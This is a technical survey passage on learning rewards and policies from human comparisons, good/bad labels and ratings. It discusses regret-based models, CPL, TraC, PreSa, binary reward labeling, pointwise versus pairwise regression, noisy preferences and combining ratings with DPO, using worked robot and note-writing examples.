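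A learned advantage can fail as a reward because its maximum may not be 0 in every state. Comparisons of equal-length segments don't determine whether a constant has been added to every step, and this constant matters when the estimate is used as a reward. In the goal example, a step away and a step back have a total advantage of −2. If training adds 0.5 to every step, the round trip earns −1 and the robot still heads for the goal. If it adds 1.5, the round trip earns +1, so the robot can go back and forth forever. Acting greedily on the learned advantage avoids this problem, because the constant raises all actions in a state equally.

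Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The greedy policy and the policy obtained by treating the estimate as a reward performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, Knox and colleagues could predict which policy did better from whether the best round trip had a positive or negative total and whether the task called for the robot to finish.

One remedy is to include segments that continue past the end of an episode, with every step after the end earning 0. This moved the maxima closer to 0 but did not bring them to 0. Another is to subtract each state's maximum from the estimate, which made the two policies perform identically in 90 grid worlds. Knox and colleagues advise against subtracting the maximum, because it could change the optimal policy if annotators actually judge by partial return. The robot would then pursue the largest immediate reward and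 ignore later rewards.

Even an exact advantage depends on the conditions in which people gave their judgements. Suppose the cups dry and the stack now holds 40% of the time. A robot that learned the rewards can recalculate, get 1.2 for stacking, and change its decision, but one that learned an advantage of −0.4 for stacking will keep wiping around the cups.

Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers often train a chatbot as if the conversation ended after each reply, although it usually continues. This is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct.

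### Good/bad labels based on regret

The same argument works for labels. Suppose a person labels a segment by how good its decisions were:

P(good) = σ(sum of A* over the segment − c)

Perfect behaviour has a total advantage of 0, so annotators will approve it most of the time only if c is negative. With c = −2, they label a perfect segment "good" 88% of the time and a segment with a regret of 2 "good" half the time, so the threshold now sets how much regret they tolerate.

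Train a classifier whose logit is the sum of a score f(s, a) over the steps, minus an intercept b. With enough labels, an ideal classifier satisfies

sum of f − b = sum of A* − c

for every segment. Now take a segment and remove its last step. Subtracting the shorter segment's equation from the longer one's cancels b and c and leaves f(s, a) = A*(s, a) for the step removed. Labels on segments of different lengths therefore recover the advantage itself, and b equals c. If all segments have k steps, we can add any number d to every f and kd to b without changing the logit, which leaves the same unknown constant as in comparisons. A greedy policy is optimal in either case.

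The result needs several assumptions:

- Annotators recognise optimal actions and ignore luck.
- Their labels follow the logistic curve, with the same amount of noise as their comparisons (otherwise the advantages come out multiplied by a constant).
- All segments have the same threshold. If people tolerate more regret in longer segments, labels on mixed lengths no longer give the right constant.
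- The labelled segments cover every action the robot might take.
- The classifier adds up scores for individual steps. One that reads the whole segment and outputs a single number may predict the labels just as well, but it doesn't say which action to choose.

Imitation still fails when luck is removed from the labels. With c = −2, a safe wipe is labeled "good" 88% of the time and a stack 83%. If the robot tries both equally often, stacks make up 49% of the attempts labeled good, so a policy that imitates those attempts will stack about half the time. A greedy policy picks the action with the higher logit, which is 2 for the safe wipe and 1.6 for the stack, so it always wipes around the cups.

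### Contrastive Preference Learning

If the advantage is enough to choose actions, a developer can skip the reward and train the policy directly. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do this for comparisons. Their method, CPL, relies on the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, applied in each state with Q* in place of the return:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(Q*(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

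Here V* and Q* include the KL penalty, and V*(s) equals β log Z(s). Taking logarithms gives

A*(s, a) = β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

So the implicit reward of an action is its optimal advantage. The warm note declining the invitation, for example, has an advantage of 1.51. An advantage can be positive here because the penalty for moving away from the reference policy makes V* lower than the best return.

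For a segment, let S be the discounted sum of these implicit rewards under the policy in training. The loss is

loss = −log σ(S(winner) − S(loser))

DPO is the special case in which the segments being compared are single steps from the same state. Hejna and colleagues mostly use a version that rewards randomness in the policy instead of penalising distance from a reference policy, so π_ref does not appear in the formula.

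CPL also avoids the problem of the unknown constant, because adding a constant to a policy's log-probabilities would stop its probabilities from adding up to 1. Hejna and colleagues use this fact to prove that CPL learns the optimal policy, given unlimited regret-based comparisons and a flexible enough model.

With limited data, many policies can fit the comparisons equally well, including some that give high probability to actions that aren't in the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the score of the less preferred segment by a number between 0 and 1, which makes the loss lower for policies that make the recorded actions more likely.

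The experiments with CPL used six simulated manipulation tasks and segments of 64 steps from policies that succeeded about half the time. A nearly perfect policy supplied the regret for each segment. When each segment appeared in only one comparison, CPL did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images as input, it did about as well as a method that first learns a reward and then trains a policy on it, while using less than a quarter as many parameters and training 1.6 times as fast.

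Those comparisons followed the regret model by design. Results with human comparisons are more mixed. On datasets of 100 or 500 comparisons, CPL beat the reward-learning method on one hopping task, scoring 109 to its 89, but lost on one walking task, scoring 48 to its 72. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the single person who labelled the walking data followed fixed rules that didn't match regret.

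CPL can choose the wrong action when outcomes are random and people compare results. Suppose a wet stack that holds is worth 30, so stacking is worth 6 on average. People who compare results still prefer the safe wipe in 58% of comparisons, because the stack usually topples. CPL assigns credit only to actions, so it would favour wiping around the cups. A reward model that includes the outcome could learn that the rare success is worth far more.

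### Training the policy as a trajectory classifier

*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* uses CPL's score in a classifier of single trajectories. Its method, TraC, is for offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from recorded data and can't try anything new. The data include the true reward and cost of each step, so a program can do the labelling:

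1. Separate the trajectories whose total cost is within a limit from those that exceed it.
2. Rank the safe trajectories by return and put the top x% in the desirable set.
3. Put the bottom y% of the safe trajectories and all the unsafe ones in the undesirable set.
4. Give more weight to the best desirable trajectories and the worst safe ones in the undesirable set. All unsafe trajectories get full weight.
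5. Train a reference policy to imitate the whole dataset, then improve it with the classification loss.

Leaving out the weights, the loss is

loss = −Σ over desirable log σ(S(τ)) − Σ over undesirable log(1 − σ(S(τ)))

CPL's logit is S(winner) − S(loser), so any threshold cancels. TraC's logit is S(τ) alone, so its threshold is fixed at 0, and a policy can't make up for a wrong threshold by raising all its scores.

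Labels based on the return need a separate shift for each prompt or starting state. Labels based on regret already have V* subtracted, so one extra intercept is enough if annotators share a threshold.

TraC's labels depend on returns and costs, though, not on regret. An attempt that starts at a very dirty table may be labelled undesirable even if every decision was right. A reckless drive that happens to avoid a collision may be labelled desirable. TraC then makes the actions in that drive more likely, although undesirable trajectories may contain the same actions and make them less likely. More data averages out the luck, but the result reflects only the chance of a desirable label, so a large gain and a small one can count almost equally.

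The method works well in simulation. On 38 tasks in three groups, the paper reports rewards on a scale set by the recorded data, and costs on a scale where anything up to 1 is safe:

| Method | Navigation and speed limits | Shorter control tasks | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating safe trajectories | reward 0.34, cost 0.75 | reward 0.52, cost 0.82 | reward 0.18, cost 0.58 |
| TraC | reward 0.40, cost 0.92 | reward 0.61, cost 0.52 | reward 0.53, cost 0.55 |

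Of the methods with safe average costs, TraC had the highest reward in every group. Both the desirable and undesirable trajectories contributed in the three tasks where the paper tested them separately. Training only on undesirable trajectories usually gave very low rewards, because the policy learned what to avoid but not what to do. Pretraining the reference policy mattered even more. Without it, the average reward on the shorter control tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.12, and the cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71.

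In a follow-up, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) replace the known rewards and costs with human-style feedback. Comparisons show which segment achieved more, and good/bad labels show whether each was safe. Their method, PreSa, trains on CPL's loss and requires the policy to classify the safety labels correctly with a high enough average probability. For the labels, it subtracts the average score of the recorded segments from S. This reference point supplies the threshold that TraC lacks.

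Gong and colleagues also tried merging the two kinds of feedback into one label, counting a segment as good only if it was safe and won its comparison. On representative tasks from the same three groups, this gave average rewards of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.00, compared with 0.22, 0.28 and 0.27 for PreSa. They explain that many segments labelled good were safe but poor, and had won only because the other segment was slightly worse.

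In a small study with people on two driving tasks, evaluators judged 85% of PreSa's behaviour safe, compared with 77% for CPL trained on overall preferences that mixed safety with performance. This suggests that asking about safety and performance separately can be more useful than asking for one overall comparison.

### Turning comparisons into rewards of +1 and −1

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Reward Labeling*, convert comparisons into labels so that developers can use, without changes, the many offline algorithms that need a reward for every step. They give every step of the winning segment a reward of +1 and every step of the losing segment −1.

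Xu and colleagues prove that this is the best fit, even though a winning segment may contain bad steps, if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no combination of state and action appears twice in the data. Raising the reward of a winning step or lowering the reward of a losing step always makes the recorded choice more likely. Because no step appears twice, each reward can be adjusted separately, so the best fit gives every winning step a reward of 1 and every losing step a reward of −1.

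They then compare two ways of training a reward model. One fits the comparisons directly. The other fits the +1 and −1 labels by minimising the absolute error. Their theorem connects the two in three cases:

- If no state-action combination repeats, both have the same best solution.
- If the comparison loss is a linear function of the difference in total reward, the two losses are equal apart from a constant and a scale factor.
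- For any single pair of segments, both losses push the model's parameters in the same direction.

The equivalence is limited in all three cases. The first requires a model flexible enough to memorise every recorded step, and doesn't cover steps outside the data. Its solution also doesn't approach the true reward, because a narrow win and an overwhelming one get the same labels. The second requires a linear loss, which excludes cross-entropy, the usual choice. In the third, the updates for each pair match in direction but not in size. Cross-entropy gives less weight to pairs the model already predicts well, so the combined update from the whole dataset can point in a different direction.

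The rule's effect on the gaps is visible when steps repeat. If the warm note wins 80% of its comparisons with the curt one, its average label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the curt note's is −0.6. The gap is 1.2, compared with 1.386 for Bradley-Terry. In general, the average label is twice the win rate minus 1, so an algorithm that learns average rewards in a one-step task maximises the same win rate as IPO, on a different scale. The absolute error in the theorem is even less informative, because it is lowest when each note gets its more common label. The notes would get +1 and −1 whether the warm one won 80% or 51% of the time.

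Labelling every step can also distort tasks of variable length. If each step of a winner gets a reward of 1, a five-step winner gets 5 in total and a 30-step winner gets 30, even if the shorter one is better. Labelling every step is safer when all episodes have the same length.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets of simulated running, hopping and walking. They generated comparisons of 20-step clips from the Bradley-Terry model with true partial returns, so luck and regret played no part. The total scores across the nine datasets were:

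| Source of the rewards | Total score |
|---|---|
| True rewards | 765 |
| +1 and −1 labels | 587 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 506 |
| IPL, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model | 351 |

The binary labels did better than the reward model on seven of the nine datasets. On the three that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour, they nearly matched or slightly beat the true rewards. This may be because clips from the expert usually won there, so the labels mostly marked which behaviour to follow. On a hopping dataset recorded while a policy was still learning, the labels scored 29 and the true rewards 94.

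The binary labels also did at least as well as the reward model when the same clips appeared in several comparisons, although the proof doesn't cover that case. Xu and colleagues suggest that the labels preserve more information, because the average gap between winning and losing steps was 1.6 to 1.9, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for the reward model. The size of the gap is weak evidence for this, since multiplying all the reward model's scores by five would widen its gap to about the same size without adding information.

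## What limited data and inconsistent annotators change

Good/bad labels and comparisons can lead to the same optimal policy when there is unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit it. In practice, they can lead to different policies because the data is limited, the reward model can't represent every pattern in it, and annotators make mistakes and change their standards.

### Single scores or differences

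*Pointwise or Pairwise* compares two ways of learning from the same numerical scores. The dataset has N_x prompts. Each has N_a responses drawn from a reference policy, and each response has a noisy score. One method, value regression, fits the scores one at a time and minimises

(f(x, a) − score of a)²

The other, value difference regression, fits the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt:

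((f(x, a) − f(x, a′)) − (score of a − score of a′))²

The theorems about these methods cover numerical scores with squared loss, not good/bad labels or cross-entropy, and the paper leaves the Bradley-Terry version as an open question. A developer could enter labels as scores of 0 and 1, but the model would then learn the probability of a "good" label. A stricter threshold lowers every logit by the same amount but lowers probabilities by different amounts, so its effect would no longer be a simple prompt offset.

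The main assumption is that the true reward has two parts:

r(x, a) = f*(x, a) + b*(x)

The model must be able to represent f*, but the prompt offset b* can be any function of the prompt, so the model may be unable to learn it.

Here is an example of the harm this can do. Annotators score two notes declining a wedding invitation and two condolence letters. For both prompts, each extra sentence adds 1 to the score, but the annotators are much harsher about the letters:

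| Response | Sentences | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter note | 1 | 8 |
| Longer note | 2 | 9 |
| Shorter letter | 5 | 3 |
| Longer letter | 6 | 4 |

The reward model multiplies the number of sentences by a weight and adds the same intercept for every prompt. Fitting it to the single scores gives a weight of −1.12, because the long texts are mostly the harshly judged letters. The model then wrongly picks the shorter response to both prompts. Fitting it to the differences gives a weight of exactly 1, and the model picks the right response to both.

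The same thing can happen with good/bad labels. If the true logits are 2 and 3 for the notes and −3 and −2 for the letters, a classifier with the same two parameters learns a weight of −1.14, no matter how many labels it gets. Giving every training prompt its own intercept would solve the problem in both cases, and the developer can drop these intercepts after training.

### What the bounds say

*Pointwise or Pairwise* first considers a model chosen from a finite list of M candidates. It measures the average squared error in the scores after subtracting each prompt's average, so an error that is the same for every response to a prompt doesn't count. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

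single scores: 2ε + [(22F² + 4F·R_max)/N_x + 18v/N] × log(M/δ)

differences: (8/3) × [7F²/N_x + (12v + 8F·R_max)/N] × log(2M/δ)

Here N = N_x × N_a is the total number of scores, v bounds the variance of their noise, F is the largest output of any candidate, and R_max is the largest possible score. The term ε is the squared error of the best candidate, including any error caused by prompt offsets.

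The 2ε remains with single scores however much data there is, but disappears with differences. Adding responses to each prompt also shrinks the term with R_max for differences but not for single scores. With 1,000 prompts, F = 1 and R_max = 10, and leaving out the logarithm, going from 8 to 64 responses per prompt reduces this term from 0.027 to 0.003 for differences, while it stays at 0.04 for single scores. Adding responses doesn't remove the F²/N_x term for either method, because more responses to old prompts don't show how the model will do on new ones.

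These are upper bounds, so a smaller one doesn't prove that a method is better. But the paper includes a constructed case in which value regression fails and value difference regression finds the optimal policy.

In the paper, the bound on lost reward is the square root of the bound on error, multiplied by 2√(C − 1). C is large if the model might choose a response that the reference policy rarely writes. If the reference policy gives every response the model might choose a probability of at least 10%, C is at most 10 and the factor is at most 6. Any particular long text has a tiny probability, so the guarantee is weak for a language model writing freely.

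For linear models, which score a response by a weighted sum of d features, neither method is always better. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

single scores: ε + (terms that vanish if ε = 0) + vd/N + R_max²α₀²d/N²

differences: vd_C/N + R_max²α_C²d_C/N²

Here d_C is the number of independent ways in which responses to the same prompt can differ. The number α₀ measures how extreme the features of one response can be relative to typical features, and α_C measures the same for the difference in features between two responses.

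One of the paper's examples has one prompt and one feature. Suppose the feature is 2 for a warm note and 1 for a curt one, and only one note in 100 is warm. Under the model, a warm note is worth exactly twice as much as a curt one, so the scores of curt notes are enough to find the weight. Differences give information about the weight only in the 2% of pairs that contain one note of each kind. α_C² is 13 times α₀², which makes the last term of the bound 13 times as large for differences. In another example, a feature marks a rare kind of prompt, and differences do better because the feature cancels within each pair.

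A simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses each shows both effects. Responses to the same prompt were mostly alike in the only feature that mattered. Without prompt offsets, single scores gave better policies than score differences in every run where the responses differed at all. As the offsets grew, score differences began to give better policies.

The paper also tests linear models on 1,000 prompts from seven datasets. Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter language model, wrote 1,000 responses to each prompt, and three existing reward models scored them. The linear models trained on 800 of the prompts and chose responses to the other 200. With at least 64 scored responses per training prompt, training on differences led to significantly better choices for all three reward models. With 512, it reduced the shortfall in reward by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. But people rarely judge 64 responses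 to one prompt, and the paper concludes that the better method depends on how many scored responses each prompt has.

### What pairing throws away

Pairing discards more data with good/bad labels than with numerical scores. If two responses have the same score, value difference regression learns that they are about equally good. Two "good" labels don't show this, because one response could be excellent and the other barely passable. The pairwise method that cancels the annotator's threshold therefore uses only pairs with different labels. If annotators approve 95% of responses, fewer than 10% of pairs have different labels.

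Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, each with two labelled responses. Half of the prompts elicit warm responses 98% of the time, and the other half elicit curt ones 98% of the time. Annotators approve 90% of warm responses and 50% of curt ones, so the true difference in approval logits is log 9, or about 2.20.

| | Single labels | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Usable data | 2,000 labels | About 20 pairs |
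| Standard error of the difference | 0.12 | 0.75 |

Only 39 of the 1,000 pairs contain one warm and one curt response, and half of those have equal labels. In this case, the developer should use the single labels.

Now suppose annotators are also more lenient about the prompts that elicit warm responses, by 1 on the logit scale. With single labels, most of that leniency shows up as an effect of warmth, so the estimated difference is about 0.95 too high, and collecting more prompts doesn't correct it. The pairs still give the right answer on average, but an estimate from only 20 pairs could easily be just as far off by chance. A developer would need several times as many prompts before pairing was clearly worthwhile.

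### Biased ratings

In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) try to explain why comparisons have often worked better than ratings in practice. In their model, an annotator's average rating is h(r), where r is the true reward and h is an order-preserving transformation. The annotator therefore ranks responses correctly on average but misjudges the gaps between them. In their main example, r lies between 0 and 1 and h(r) = r². Responses worth 0.1 and 0.2 get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, which are hard to tell apart if the ratings are noisy.

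The learner averages the ratings of each response, subtracts a penalty for having few of them, and chooses the highest result. Ji and colleagues prove two results about its weaknesses:

- Even if the data cover every response equally, there are problems in which the loss of reward shrinks no faster than h⁻¹(√(V/n)), where V is the variance of the ratings and n is their number. If h(r) = r², this is proportional to n^(−1/4), so making the loss ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many ratings.
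- If the data only have to cover the responses that the optimal policy uses, the loss may never reach zero. Some responses may have only a few ratings, and the noise can produce extreme ratings more often than a penalty based on the variance allows for.

With Bradley-Terry comparisons and suitable data, the loss shrinks like n^(−1/2), so a tenfold improvement takes only 100 times as many comparisons.

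Much of this advantage comes from assuming that ratings are biased and comparisons aren't. When Ji and colleagues give comparisons the same bias, so that annotators prefer a to b with probability σ(h(r_a) − h(r_b)), comparisons have no provable advantage. For a choice between two responses, they state that ratings need fewer than 0.25v times as many samples as comparisons, where v is the variance of the rating noise. Ratings would then be at least as efficient whenever v is 4 or less. For normally distributed noise, a direct calculation gives a ratio of about v, so the two are about equally efficient when v is near 1. A variance of 1 is still a lot of noise on a scale from 0 to 1, so their conclusion still holds.

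The reward scale also puts comparisons at a disadvantage here. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a Bradley-Terry annotator picks the better of two responses at most 73% of the time. Comparisons would be more efficient if annotators picked the better response more consistently.

Because comparisons work well in practice, Ji and colleagues infer that people are probably less biased when making them. This is plausible, but they didn't measure bias. Prompt offsets could also explain the success, but their model omits them because it uses the same h for every prompt and annotator.

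Like other order-preserving transformations, h can also change the optimal policy. The table robot's three returns of 0, 1 and 3 can be rescaled to 0, 1/3 and 1, and squaring those gives 0, 1/9 and 1. If the robot uses the squared values as its reward, it will try to stack the cups whenever its chance of success is above 11%, although stacking is only worthwhile above 33%. It would make the same mistake if it learned from comparisons with this bias.

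### How many questions comparisons require

Reinforcement learning algorithms normally expect a reward for everything they try, and comparisons don't supply one directly. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, describe an interface that converts comparisons into rewards, so that a developer can use an existing algorithm. It keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far, along with one fixed trajectory, τ₀. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new trajectory, the interface does the following:

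1. It checks whether the remaining reward functions nearly agree on the difference between the new trajectory's return and that of τ₀.
2. If they do, it returns that difference without asking anyone.
3. If they don't, people compare the new trajectory with τ₀ many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a difference in return, using the logit in the Bradley-Terry case.
4. It discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

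Every question involves the same τ₀, so each answer is equivalent to a good/bad label with a threshold of R(τ₀). The interface could therefore use good/bad labels directly, as long as the annotators' threshold stayed fixed.

Wang, Liu and Jin prove that an algorithm with this interface needs no more attempts at the task than the same algorithm with visible rewards, provided it can tolerate small errors in the reward. The number of questions is at most proportional to

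d²/(α²g²)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d measures the complexity of the set of reward functions, g is the size of the errors that the algorithm tolerates, and α is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over all possible differences in return. The bound doesn't grow with the number of attempts, because the interface stops asking once it knows enough.

A small slope can make the number of questions very large. The slope is 0.105 at a difference of 2 but only 0.000045 at a difference of 10, so the bound is about 5 million times as large if returns can differ by 10 rather than 2. The same problem makes one label for a long episode uninformative. Choosing a τ₀ of medium quality would help, because fewer trajectories would be far better or far worse than it.

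The result also requires knowing the curve. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that if the curve could be either of two candidates, the comparisons may not determine the optimal policy.

### Wrong answers in comparisons

Annotators sometimes pick the wrong response by accident. Suppose this reverses 20% of Bradley-Terry answers. A response with a return of 3 then beats one with a return of 1 in 73% of comparisons instead of 88%, and the learned reward gap between them is 0.99 instead of 2. The gap between returns of 1 and 0 falls from 1 to 0.57. Comparing 3 with 0 directly gives a gap of 1.22, which is less than the sum of the other two, so no reward function fits all three comparisons exactly.

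Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, replace cross-entropy with a loss that flipped answers don't distort. Let z be the winner's score minus the loser's. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z). If a share ε of the answers are flipped, the expected loss for a comparison is

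(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

If ε is below 0.5, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so the scores that minimise the loss are the same as without the flips.

However, a symmetric loss recovers only the order of the returns. The sigmoid loss, like KTO's, treats a 51% preference the same as a 99% one because the ideal gap between the returns is infinite in both cases.

Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a reward ranks responses in the right order, the KL-penalised optimum has a higher expected return than the reference policy. Optimising such a reward always moves probability towards better responses, but the resulting policy can still be far from optimal for the true return.

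Nishimori and colleagues also argue that the method handles one-sided mistakes. Swapping the two responses in a comparison reverses the answer, so a tendency to favour whichever response appears first becomes random flipping when the order is random. This argument is harder to apply to their own example of an annotator who always favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3.5's, because that annotator is reacting to the text and the bias remains after swapping. They acknowledge that their theory assumes mistakes don't depend on the responses, and that in practice annotators are more likely to confuse similar responses.

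In one experiment, a reward model learned from 10,000 comparisons of handwritten digits, where a larger digit had a higher reward. In another, they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model directly on 20,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data or from UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini judged its responses against reference responses:

| Added flips | Digits: cross-entropy | Digits: sigmoid loss | UltraFeedback: DPO | UltraFeedback: sigmoid loss |
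|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 91.2% | 60.3% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 85.6% | 58.3% | 63.5% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 68.8% | 55.5% | 60.7% |

The digit columns show how often the model identified the larger digit, and the others show win rates. With unlimited data, cross-entropy would also order the digits correctly, so the large difference in the first experiment must come from how each loss performs with limited data. On Anthropic's data, flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 84.5% to 79.6% and the sigmoid loss's from 85.8% to 82.1%. Sun and colleagues' good/bad classifiers also lost less accuracy than Bradley-Terry as labeling mistakes became more common.

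### Using ratings and comparisons together

Numerical ratings can supply the gaps that a few comparisons can't. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add the difference between two responses' ratings to DPO. Let g be the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, and let Δ be the winner's rating minus the loser's. One of their methods, ML-RDPO, minimises

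−log σ(g) + (Δ − g)²/(2V)

The first term is the DPO loss, and the second pulls g towards the rating gap. V is the assumed variance of the rating gaps, so a smaller V gives the ratings more weight.

Suppose the warm note wins its only comparison with the curt one, and its rating is 2 points higher. DPO alone would push g towards infinity. The combined loss is lowest at g = 2.11 if V is 1 and at 2.66 if V is 10. With unlimited data, the method has the same optimal policy as DPO if the average rating gap equals the gap in return, which requires ratings to be on the same scale as the return. If one rating point is worth half a unit of return, the two terms of the loss are minimized at different gaps.

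For a given amount of data, the bound on ML-RDPO's squared error contains the smaller of e^(R_max)·R_max² and R_max² + V, where R_max is the largest possible return. With R_max = 10 and V = 1, the two terms are about 2.2 million and 101. Unlike a comparison, a rating can measure a large gap directly.

A second method, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of the rating gap inside the DPO loss:

−log σ(g − (β/β₁)Δ)

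The developer sets β₁ lower the more they trust the ratings. This choice changes the optimal policy even if the ratings are perfect. With unlimited comparisons, g − (β/β₁)Δ approaches the true gap, so with perfect ratings g approaches (1 + β/β₁) times that gap. In their main experiments, Viano and colleagues set both β and β₁ to 0.1, which doubles the gap, as halving the KL penalty would. Their theorem accounts for this by measuring RDPO against an objective with the smaller penalty.

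Across three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks, RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six combinations and the second or third highest in the others. Part of its advantage over DPO may come from the weaker KL penalty, since DPO also used β = 0.1. ML-RDPO was less consistent, but it still beat DPO when only half of the training examples had ratings.

The researchers also corrupted the ratings by swapping the winner's and loser's scores in 10% or 30% of the data. RDPO's performance quickly got worse with β₁ = 1/40 but hardly changed with β₁ = 1/10. All the ratings came from GPT-4, so the experiments don't show how well the methods work with the kinds of errors human raters make.

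### Does one return drive both judgements?

The results on combining ratings with comparisons assume that both reflect the same return, and replacing comparisons with good/bad labels requires the same assumption. Since this is an assumption about people, it needs testing on people who have both compared and labeled the same responses.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) measures consistency by converting the ratings of two responses into "first better", "second better" or "equal" and checking whether the result matches the direct comparison. The same measure works for good/bad labels, but a low score doesn't show that people used two different standards.

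Suppose a single return drives everything, and two responses have returns of 3 and 1. Annotators label each response and then compare the two, without the option of calling them equal:

| | c = 1 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different labels | 50% | 29% |
| Labels match the comparison, all pairs | 40% | 23% |
| Labels match the comparison, pairs with different labels only | 79% | 79% |

In both columns, the labels fail to match most of the comparisons, even though the shared-return assumption holds exactly. Most mismatches occur because both items in a pair get the same label, and the rest are ordinary mistakes. Two independent comparisons of the same pair would also agree only 79% of the time, so a consistency rate needs a baseline, such as how often annotators agree with their own earlier comparisons.

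A sharper test uses only the pairs in which one annotator labelled exactly one response "good". If labels and comparisons reflect the same return, the better response should be the one labelled good in 88% of these pairs and should win 88% of direct comparisons. If labels are noisier than comparisons, the percentages will differ, but the logits should differ by the same factor for every pair of responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) supplements ratings with preferences, and such data allow a similar test for ratings.

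If the test fails, more data won't make the two methods agree. Suppose annotators label notes mainly by whether they contain mistakes but compare them mainly by warmth. They label a plain note without mistakes "good" 90% of the time and a warm note with a typo "good" 40% of the time, but they prefer the warm note in 80% of direct comparisons. A reward learned from the labels puts the plain note ahead by 2.60, while one learned from the comparisons puts the warm note ahead by 1.39. The developer then has to decide which question the annotators should have answered.

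Comparisons may not fit any return, for example if most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Good/bad labels would not reveal this cycle, because each response has its own approval rate, and approval rates always form a ranking. For such preferences, Wang, Liu and Jin aim for a von Neumann winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If all three preferences in the cycle are equally strong, that policy chooses each response a third of the time. A policy that maximises the approval rate would instead always choose the response with the highest rate, even though most people prefer one of the other two to it.
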